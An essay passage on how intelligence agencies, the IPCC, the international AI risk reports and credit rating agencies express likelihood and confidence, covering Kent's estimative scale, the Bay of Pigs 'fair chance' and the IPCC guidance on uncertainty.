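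Kent then put the same question to the other board members, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Some twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and the board had accepted a sentence that hid its members' disagreement over whether an attack was more likely than not. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing only on phrases.

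### Kent's table and the "poets"

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, set out to define the words with numbers. They started with eleven phrases and gave each its own odds, but soon decided that intelligence evidence could not support such fine distinctions. On the second attempt they started with the numbers and made an anchored scale with only five ranges. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5 points.

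The scale excluded the word "possible". Analysts were to use it, without any adjective, for something that was neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate. This gave them an honest way to decline to state a probability. The phrase "serious possibility" broke the rule because "serious" suggests odds without specifying them.

Kent saw that a word could mislead even readers who knew the table. If his office wrote that Castro was "unlikely" to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, it meant about a 25% chance that he would. In a footnote, Kent conceded that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, yet calling it "improbable" would probably sound much more dismissive than the analyst intended.

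Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he disparagingly called "poets", resisted the idea. One told him that he was using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". The poets wanted to keep phrases such as "may well", which Kent thought let a writer suggest odds that the evidence could not support. He granted them one strong point, that many readers are poets too and will miss a careful writer's distinctions. Kent gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate and settled for pestering his colleagues.

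Even people who wanted these words defined used different definitions. Photo interpreters wrote "possible" where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". David Wark's survey, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

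### A "fair chance" in Cuba

In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, assessed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They listed several weaknesses and concluded that "timely execution of this plan has a fair chance of ultimate success". The invasion failed that April. About fifteen years later the report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, told the historian Peter Wyden that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at roughly three in ten. Gray had meant "fair" as a warning, like a grade of C, and still regretted not insisting on figures.

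Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, compares how others understood the phrase. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled taking it as Gray intended. The commandant of the Marine Corps thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". President Kennedy complained afterwards that the Chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work". *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a more recent workshop poll by the forecasting company Good Judgment, in which interpretations of the phrase ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

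Gray recalled the "three in ten" figure long after the invasion failed, and the failure may have affected his memory. A figure of 30% alone would also have been incomplete, because the Chiefs had judged two separate outcomes. They were favourable about initial military success, but wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. They were also assessing a landing at Trinidad, as the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* shows, whereas the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy needed a probability for a defined event, and a new one when the plan changed.

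### The American and British scales

The US intelligence agencies now have an official scale of the kind Kent wanted. The National Intelligence University traces the scale to the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which led Congress to require reviews of how analysts express uncertainty. The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Its scale has seven bands of likelihood, which remain after later amendments on an ombudsman's office and annual training. British analysts use a seven-range "Probability Yardstick", described in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

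The lower parts of the scales matter most for catastrophic risks.

| Kent, 1964 | ODNI, Directive 203 | UK government yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |
| (no term) | Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
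| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% |

The upper US bands mirror the lower ones, so "likely" means 55–80% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. An American analyst may call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who estimates a 7% chance has no matching term. Kent would have disliked "realistic possibility" because it adds an adjective to "possibility", but a reader who has the yardstick knows what the phrase means.

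Directive 203 also requires analysts to keep likelihood apart from confidence. Analysts may report both, but never in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two. If a report says "we have moderate confidence that an attack is unlikely", some readers will take "moderate" as a comment on the sources and others as a reason to raise the probability of an attack. The British system has a separate set of confidence ratings.

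Analysts don't always follow these rules. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, which included a chart of the approved likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about how likely this was or about how good the evidence was.

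A former practitioner wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the Directive 203 framework. Analysts routinely use "likely" and "unlikely" in their ordinary senses, so a reader who sees "unlikely" in an assessment has to work out whether the writer meant 20–45% or no specific range.

### The man in the compound

Numbers alone do not prevent this confusion. In spring 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) collected the answers from published accounts. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people put it at about 80%, and a few put it as low as 30% or 40%. Obama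 complained that the discussion had offered "not more certainty but more confusion".

The confusion was about what the figures measured. Participants spoke of their "confidence level" when they meant the likelihood that bin Laden was there. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, later dismissed the exercise as "percentages of confidence". The advisers' figures ranged from 30% to 95%, and Morell said that everyone had seen the same intelligence but differed because of past experience. By his account, the spread was not a measure of how poor the evidence was. Morell himself had worked on the Iraq weapons estimate and had learned to distrust circumstantial cases.

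Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the president should have received two things, one of which was a single probability. If estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the president should act on their average, about 69%. The low estimates deserved less weight, because they came from a "red team" whose job was to argue the sceptical side. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, Obama settled on about 50/50, which suggests that he gave the red team too much weight. John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* rejects that reading of Obama's remarks. People who think some evidence supports only a range of probabilities would object to averaging the estimates.

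The other thing was a statement of how far the probability might move if the president waited. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this is the most useful meaning of "confidence". If another month of surveillance would probably identify the man in the compound, a 69% estimate is a reason to hold off. If only a raid would identify him, there is no reason to wait for a better estimate. A president told only that confidence is "moderate" cannot tell which situation he is in.

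Averaging goes wrong when analysts have seen different evidence. In another of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts each start with a 5% estimate of the chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts should give a higher estimate than either of them. Learning of the imports multiplied the first analyst's odds of war by about 8, and learning of the exercises multiplied the second's by about 13. If the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when war is coming and when it isn't, together they raise the odds from 1:19 to about 5.4:1, a probability of 84%.

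### How accurate are the analysts?

The best evidence from inside an agency on whether analysts' probabilities are informative comes from Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. They studied 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of a Canadian government assessment unit between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put a number beside each unconditional forecast in their internal drafts, choosing from nine values between 0/10 and 10/10. One wrote that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts later determined what had happened.

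Mandel and Barnes analysed 1,514 forecasts, of which 94% were on the correct side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, the overall share of events that occurred, would have scored 0.240. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. They were even more cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

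Some of this success may reflect the choice of questions, since the forecasts came from the analysts' own reports, while the experts in most forecasting studies answer questions that someone else has set. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numbered forecasts because nobody could say clearly whether the event had occurred. They excluded another 16% of the unconditional forecasts because the analyst had written something like "could" or "might" instead of a number. They tested both exclusions by giving the doubtful cases middling values, and the average score worsened only to 0.090 in one test and 0.097 in the other.

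The unit removed the numbers from the finished reports, so readers saw only the words. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) converted 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and again found that the forecasts were very well calibrated but too cautious. Both studies show that the analysts' judgements contained a lot of information, but they don't show how much of it reached readers.

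Readers may interpret a verbal report to fit their own opinions. In one comparison of intelligence reports with a prediction market, people read the reports and wrote down the probabilities they thought the reports implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on that work, points out that these probabilities correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts. The reports may have persuaded the readers, but the same correlation would also appear if the readers had read their own opinions into the reports, as Kennedy's advisers did with "fair chance".

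### What rounding costs

Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered matters such as elections and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the band it fell in, so that under Directive 203 a forecast of 62% became 67.5%, the middle of "likely", and then recalculated the Brier scores. The table gives the average increase in error.

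| Rounding scheme | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bands of Directive 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, like "we judge" and its opposite | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Crude scales clearly lose information, especially from the best forecasters, though their errors were so small to begin with that even modest increases are large in percentage terms. The loss under Directive 203 is consistent but tiny for most forecasters. Friedman and colleagues also calculated how many equal bands each question needed before rounding stopped measurably reducing accuracy. The average was about six, and 42% of questions needed more than seven. For everyday geopolitical questions, a seven-band scale with well-chosen edges is nearly good enough if readers know the bands and use the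 midpoints, as the study assumed. A reader who takes "fair chance" to mean 60% when the analyst meant 30% introduces far more error than rounding does.

### The objection from false precision

Many analysts nonetheless think numbers make estimates seem more precise than they are. In a leading textbook on intelligence, Mark Lowenthal asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", because he doubts that analysts can make such fine distinctions. The US National Intelligence Council had a different concern, that readers would trust a number too much. It explained in 2007 that it used words because numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

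The tournament results count against Lowenthal's complaint, at least for events a few months away. Rounding made the forecasts worse, which would not have happened if the difference between 60% and 70% were only a matter of mood. The ability to make fine distinctions was also not limited to Kent's "mathematicians". Numeracy, education and thinking style predicted almost none of that ability once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill, while practice, teamwork and an hour's training in probability were all associated with finer judgements.

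The objection does have some force for estimates near 0% and 100%. When Friedman and colleagues rounded ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates into seven equal bands, the median error fell slightly, apparently because many of these forecasters had been overconfident. The same rounding made superforecasters less accurate, so their extreme estimates contained real information. A reader who sees "0.5%" in a risk assessment therefore has good reason to ask about the forecaster's track record.

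There is less evidence on the Council's worry about readers. Friedman reports that, in experiments with national security professionals, explicit probabilities made decision makers more cautious about risking lives and resources. If numbers gave them false assurance, one would expect them to be less cautious. Kent's office used a cruder safeguard when it had to produce tables on how a foreign power might divide a stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. It labelled the tables as assumptions for planning and printed a warning across them in red, in case anyone separated them from the caveats.

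### The bottom of the scale

All this evidence concerns fairly frequent events, and the scales suit them. The lowest band of Directive 203 runs from 1% to 5%. An analyst who believes a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance must therefore write "remote" or "almost no chance", the same words used for one in a hundred. A reader who then took the midpoint of the band, 3%, would overstate the risk by a factor of 30,000.

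The rounding study could hardly have detected this problem, because under the Brier score, someone who believes an event has a one-in-a-million chance but reports 3% adds only about 0.0009 to her expected penalty. The Canadian analysts' scale was even coarser, with nothing between 0 and 1 in 10. Mandel and Barnes found that changing every 10% forecast to zero improved the analysts' calibration. Although that correction is reasonable for ordinary political questions, it is reckless for catastrophes.

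Governments use smaller probabilities elsewhere. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), assessors generally include a risk in Britain's National Security Risk Assessment if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will occur in the next year. For deliberate attacks, they can instead rely on credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability. A risk at the 1 in 100,000 threshold and one 5,000 times as likely would both be a "remote chance" on the British intelligence yardstick.

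## Climate assessments and the separation of likelihood from confidence

Climate scientists often put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, which American intelligence analysts are not allowed to do, and they have written rules for how the two fit together. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for 195 governments, and its reports contain thousands of findings with labels such as "very likely" or "high confidence". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both kinds of label and sets out when the evidence is good enough for a probability and when it supports only a rating.

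### The two scales

Confidence is an ordinal rating with five levels, from "very low" to "very high". To choose a level, a chapter team first judges the evidence behind a finding as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team then judges how far the experts and studies agree, as "low", "medium" or "high". More evidence and more agreement both raise confidence, but no formula converts the two judgements into a level, so two teams could give different levels to "medium evidence, high agreement". If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two judgements and assigns no confidence level.

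Likelihood is an anchored scale. Each term stands for a range of probability, though Mastrandrea and colleagues allow the edges to be "fuzzy".

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100% and "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%.

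These ranges overlap, unlike the American intelligence bands. An outcome with a 97% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", so an author who writes "likely" has not ruled out 97%. Most readers will assume she has ruled it out, because she could have written "very likely". The overlap lets authors state only as much as they can defend, but a reader who needs one number can't safely take the midpoint of the range.

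Like the intelligence scales, this one does not distinguish between very small probabilities. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both one in a hundred and one in a billion. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly make up for this by advising authors to give a probability range or a full distribution instead of the words when they have enough information.

They also forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The phrase means a probability of 33 to 66%, so an author who uses it is claiming that she can rule out both a 10% and a 90% chance. If she has no idea whether a current will weaken, she should describe the poor evidence instead.

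### When authors may give a probability

Mastrandrea and colleagues sort findings into six cases, lettered A to F, by how much the authors can establish.

| What the authors can establish | What they report |
|---|---|
| A. Very little: the quantity is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known or can't be measured | Evidence and agreement only |
| B. The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
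| C. An order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| D. A range | A likelihood or probability for the range, if possible; otherwise confidence |
| E. The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, with confidence at least "high" |
| F. A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, with confidence at least "high" |

The evidence for a probability can include expert judgement, so an event can qualify for case E even if it has never happened before. Authors must have high confidence in the number. In cases E and F they don't have to state the confidence level, because a reader who knows the rules can infer it when a likelihood is given.

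In every case, the authors should give readers a "traceable account" in the chapter of how they got from the evidence to the label. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it, so they suggest asking each author to write down an estimate before the discussion starts. If Kent's board had done this, it would have discovered that its members' estimates ranged from 20% to 80% before it published "serious possibility".

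### From evidence to a published sentence

One example of the procedure is the finding on climate sensitivity, the amount the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. For the report published in 2013, the authors had several lines of evidence, including measured warming since the nineteenth century, reconstructions of ancient climates, and climate models. These supported different central values, so the authors did not give a best estimate. But they agreed on a range, which put the finding in case D.

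The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report states that equilibrium climate sensitivity is "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (high confidence), "extremely unlikely" to be below 1°C (high confidence), and "very unlikely" to be above 6°C (medium confidence).

A reader can calculate with these statements. At least 66% of the probability lies between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, so at most 34% lies outside that range. At most 10% lies above 6°C. If warming on that scale would cost a country $1 trillion, the possibility adds at most $100 billion to its expected harm. It could also add nothing, because "very unlikely" includes a probability of zero. The "medium confidence" does not enter the calculation, but it indicates that further research could move the 10% limit more easily than the others.

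Eight years later, the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report used better evidence to give a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Its "very likely" range was 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end. A single confidence label for the whole range would have hidden the lower confidence in the upper end, where warming is more dangerous.

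### Vague statements and vanishing glaciers

The 2010 rules were partly meant to fix a problem with the earlier scales. Before then, the confidence scale also used numbers, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The IPCC therefore had two probability scales, and its three working groups (physical science, impacts, and ways of limiting climate change) used them differently.

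In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures at the request of the United Nations and the IPCC. It found that the 2007 report on impacts had assigned high confidence to statements with little evidence behind them, some of which were so vague that they were hard to refute. The IPCC's 2007 synthesis stated with at least high confidence that, by 2020, yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50%. A 5% fall in two countries would be consistent with that. The IPCC could be very confident in the statement because it ruled out so little, but a hurried reader would remember the 50% figure.

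The Council recommended that authors give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and that they stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. Mastrandrea and colleagues took the numbers off the confidence scale and told authors that it "should not be interpreted probabilistically". They also warned against findings so general that they "lose substantive meaning". According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), which compares the old and new approaches, one aim was to distinguish the metrics more clearly and improve the transition from one to another.

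A different kind of error had done the most to prompt the review. The 2007 report on impacts stated that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article. Glaciologists pointed out that glaciers of that size could not melt so fast, and in January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated.

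"Very high" was a term from the confidence scale, not the likelihood scale. Japan's government noticed the problem while reviewing the draft and asked which level of likelihood the authors meant. To answer seriously, the authors would have had to go back to their source. Calibrated terms are useful here mainly because they give reviewers something specific to challenge, but they can't make a bad source reliable. The IPCC addressed that problem separately, in guidance on the use of literature and a proposed protocol for correcting errors in past reports.

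### How readers interpret "very likely"

Authors can follow every rule and still mislead readers who have their own idea of what "very likely" means. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The volunteers gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, putting "very likely" well below 90% and "very unlikely" well above 10%. Even volunteers who could consult the IPCC's table did this. Their answers also varied with their politics and their views on climate change.

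A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% thinks there is a 30% chance that the outcome will not occur, at least three times what the authors meant. If readers similarly took terms for low probabilities to mean something closer to 50%, a remote catastrophe would seem much more probable to them than the authors believe, so these errors do not always make readers complacent.

Budescu and colleagues also tried printing the numerical range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Volunteers who saw this version distinguished the terms more clearly, agreed more with one another and stayed closer to the official ranges, regardless of their politics. A 2014 study repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers everywhere took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, and printing the ranges reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

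Printing the number beside the likelihood word each time it appears is the easiest improvement to a scale that ties such words to numbers, because the company or agency has already chosen the numbers. A table in an appendix helps only readers who consult it, and Budescu's volunteers mostly ignored the table even when they had it. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite other research suggesting that readers interpret a likelihood word differently depending on the size of the consequences, so the number is also needed beside any likelihood word that describes a catastrophe.

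### Are the two scales independent?

Officially, likelihood describes the outcome and confidence describes the support for the finding, a distinction that fits the two coins from earlier well.

Likelihood and confidence are harder to keep separate when a finding contains no probability, as in "the glaciers will keep shrinking (high confidence)". Mastrandrea and colleagues define confidence as confidence in the "validity" of a finding. If this finding is valid only when the glaciers do keep shrinking, high confidence in its validity looks very much like a high probability of shrinking. A reader with a decision to make will treat it as one. The guidance forbids this but provides nothing else to use in her calculations.

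The rules also connect the two scales, since in cases E and F authors need high confidence before they may state a likelihood. In practice, authors sometimes state a likelihood with less than high confidence. The 2013 report stated with "medium confidence" that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. It is unclear how readers should use the confidence label. They might lower the 66%, widen the range in both directions, or keep the number and remember that it may change.

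In 2017 the philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill proposed assigning confidence to the probability range, so that authors could raise confidence by widening the range. The same evidence might support "66–100%" with medium confidence and "50–100%" with high confidence. Someone choosing a holiday could use the narrow range, while someone designing a dam should use the wide one because more is at stake. This would give confidence a definite role in decisions, but authors would have to supply two or three ranges for each finding. The IPCC has not adopted the idea.

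Some experts already seem to read the labels this way. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, De Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of IPCC authors from different disciplines. Respondents gave wider probability intervals for a likelihood term when it was paired with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Their intervals only partly matched the official ranges, so even the people who write the reports do not all interpret the terms as the guidance intends.

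Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* traces continuing complaints that authors apply the framework inconsistently and that the scales are not clearly distinct. He counts three scales, because evidence and agreement can appear on their own. The separation still seems worth having, because with one combined scale readers could not tell a well-supported 50% from a guess. But a confidence rating without a likelihood leaves out the quantity that decisions about safeguards depend on.

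### Low confidence in a severe outcome

The omission matters most for outcomes that would be disastrous and are poorly understood. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to reserve findings of "low" or "very low" confidence for "areas of major concern", and to explain why they are presenting those findings. Otherwise an assessment might leave out the worst possibilities because little is known about them.

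For example, in 2021 the IPCC projected a likely sea level rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 if emissions were very high. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists do not know how quickly the ice sheets might break up, and it marked this "low confidence".

Suppose a port can spend $20 million to protect itself against a 2-metre rise in sea level that would otherwise cost it $1 billion. Ignoring that the loss would come decades later, the spending is worthwhile if the probability of the rise exceeds 2%. The IPCC tells the port's managers that such a rise is possible but that the evidence is weak. It doesn't tell them whether the probability is nearer 0.1% or 10%, and they may well take "low confidence" to mean "improbable". The guidance encourages authors to give numbers for such extremes when they can, and even a range as wide as "0.1% to 10%"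 would at least have shown the managers that the evidence could not settle their decision.

IPCC authors lower their confidence when evidence is weak, whereas Anthropic raised its risk rating in August 2026 in response to increased uncertainty. Both practices are defensible, but readers of both kinds of report have to remember that "low" describes the evidence in the IPCC's confidence ratings and the danger in Anthropic's risk ratings.

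The IPCC is working on its seventh round of reports. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a February workshop paper that the IPCC has not formally endorsed, still cites the 2010 guidance as the basis for confidence statements. One aim of the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews of research could strengthen "uncertainty assessments". The workshop left little time for changes before August, when the IPCC (2026) opened the first draft of the physical science report to expert reviewers.

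### The international reports on AI

Two international bodies now assess AI for governments. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The UN General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. United Nations University (2025) notes that people have often compared this panel with the IPCC. Neither has adopted the IPCC's practice of defining its terms at the outset.

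In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) hope that a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". Their introduction describes how uneven the evidence is, but sets no probability ranges for likelihood words and no levels of confidence. The summary nevertheless uses "likely" for very different claims. One is that safety measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is close to certain because a single failure anywhere would make it true. Another is that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", a substantial forecast about the economy with no date, and readers can't tell whether the writers would give it a probability of 60% or 95%.

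They do report probabilities when someone else has elicited them. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The estimates rose to 18% assuming that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These figures concern a defined event, and readers can see that the two groups' medians differ by a factor of 2.5.

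There is nothing comparable for the gravest risk, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers must prepare for it as "a risk whose likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". They also present four scenarios for AI progress by 2030, from stagnation to systems that match or surpass humans in cognitive tasks, and call all four "plausible". They use "plausible" as Kent used "possible", to describe an outcome without stating its odds.

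Declining may be right, because under the IPCC's rules loss of control would probably fall into case A, where the processes are too poorly known for a confidence level, let alone a probability. But IPCC authors would still have to report evidence and agreement separately. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary for lawyers, highlights that experts' views on the likelihood of such scenarios vary widely. A label such as "limited evidence, low agreement" would show that the experts are divided as well as short of data, whereas "uncertain" could also describe a field in which everyone agrees that nobody knows.

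The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the UN panel's first assessment, also has no scale of likelihood or confidence, although the panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement. The panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as they gain more agency. "May" is compatible with almost any probability. "Grows significantly" describes an increase without giving the initial level of risk, much like a company's statement that a model's risk is higher than before.

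The panel comes closest to the IPCC's method in a list of topics on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". One topic is the use of AI by terrorists and other private actors to make chemical or biological weapons. The panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed for bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". This fits the IPCC's case B, in which the direction is known but the size is not, and which calls for a confidence rating on the direction alone. Loss of control is not on the list, but the list gives only examples, so a reader can't infer that the panel has reached confident conclusions about it. A confidence level beside each finding would have shown whether it had.

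Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made a similar complaint a week after publication, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object that the panel presents a consensus and acknowledges disagreement only by noting that no member endorses every point. They ask the panel to set out competing views and adopt calibrated terms for confidence and uncertainty, so that readers can see how well the evidence supports each view.

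The panel could do so in its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027. It may first have to settle who decides its working methods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that governments founded the panel without specifying how it would set them, whereas the IPCC has a plenary of member governments for that purpose. Copying a table of terms would be easy, but it would be harder to get forty experts to write down separate estimates before they discuss them, and then to publish how they reached each label.

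## Credit ratings read as default probabilities

The AI panels have no past catastrophes to check their words against, but credit rating agencies see borrowers default every year. S&P Global (2025), which owns one of the three big agencies, counted 145 corporate defaults in 2024. The agencies also publish definitions of their ratings and decades of results. Their ratings of mortgage securities still failed disastrously. Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 of these securities in 2006 and 2007, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, and by 2010 they had cut many of the AAA ratings to junk.

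### What AAA means

A credit rating is a grade for a borrower or a bond. S&P's scale runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC to D, for default. Plus and minus signs divide most of these grades into smaller steps called notches. Moody's uses Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on. Ratings of BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative grade", also called junk.

All three agencies deny that the letters are probabilities. Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024) states that ratings "do not imply or convey a specific statistical probability of default". S&P Global Ratings (2009) calls its ratings relative rankings. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023) describes the agency's ratings as "ordinal, horizon-free", meaning they rank risks without reference to any time period.

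The agencies differ in what they rank. S&P gives most weight to the likelihood of default, then considers who gets paid first, how much investors would recover and how suddenly the borrower might fail. It has no formula for combining these. Moody's considers expected loss, the probability of default multiplied by the share of the money lost in a default. A bond with a 2% chance of default and a 50% loss has the same expected loss, 1%, as a bond with a 4% chance and a 25% loss, so the two can deserve the same Moody's rating although the second is twice as likely to default.

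S&P also links each rating to a level of economic stress. An AAA borrower should be able to survive something like the Great Depression, when US output fell 26.5% and unemployment reached 24.9%. A BBB borrower should be able to survive a 3% fall in output and 10% unemployment. S&P does not estimate how probable such conditions are. A reader could use her own probability of another Great Depression to estimate a rough default rate for AAA, but that estimate would be hers, not S&P's.

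Moody's has a good reason for not tying its ratings to fixed default rates. Defaults rise in every grade during a recession, so if Aaa meant a particular default rate, Moody's would have to downgrade borrowers in bulk when a recession began and reverse most of the changes soon afterwards. Relative ratings are steadier, but investors have to judge for themselves how risky the whole market has become.

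### How the letters acquired numbers

The agencies publish default rates beside their letter ratings. S&P Global reports that 0.91% of BBB companies default within three years, compared with 4.17% of BB companies and 12.41% of B companies. S&P Global Ratings says that reading "BB" as "about 4%" is a misuse of these statistics. Its records support the warning, because the default rate for a single rating can differ greatly between years. Among the companies it rated B, 16.25% defaulted in 1991 and none defaulted in 2007.

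To rate securities built from pools of loans, Moody's used models to estimate each security's expected loss, then assigned a rating by comparing that estimate with the limit for each letter. The limits came from a table of "idealized" rates that Moody's had drawn up in 1989. It set the ten-year default rates for four middle and lower ratings equal to the historical rates for companies since 1970, set the rates for Aaa and Aa2 below the historical ones, and interpolated the rest.

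In March 2007 Moody's told investors that it intended each rating symbol to have the same expected loss rate, over a given period, across everything on its Global Scale. An investor who treated Aaa as a number that year was therefore following Moody's own description. The passage appears in the statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's 2017 *Settlement Agreement* with Moody's. By 2023 Moody's was writing that its ratings "do not target specific default rates or expected loss rates", though its models still used the 1989 table.

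Regulators went further and used the letters to calculate how much capital banks needed. Under US rules adopted in 2001, a bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of AAA mortgage securities it held, $8 for BBB and $16 for BB. The rules thus treated a BBB security as five times as risky as an AAA one, a ratio that no agency's definition supports. The American Prospect reported that banks wanted AAA securities mainly because of the lower capital requirement. Many other investors had rules that set a minimum rating for anything they bought.

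### From mortgages to AAA

*The Economics of Structured Finance*, by Coval, Jurek and Stafford, describes the basic method as pooling assets and selling prioritised claims on them, called tranches. If some borrowers in a pool of mortgages stop paying, the holders of the lowest tranche take the first losses, and the holders of the top tranche lose nothing until the tranches below have been wiped out. Claims on a pool of home loans are called residential mortgage-backed securities. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, repeats the process with a pool of bonds, which before 2008 were often tranches of mortgage-backed securities.

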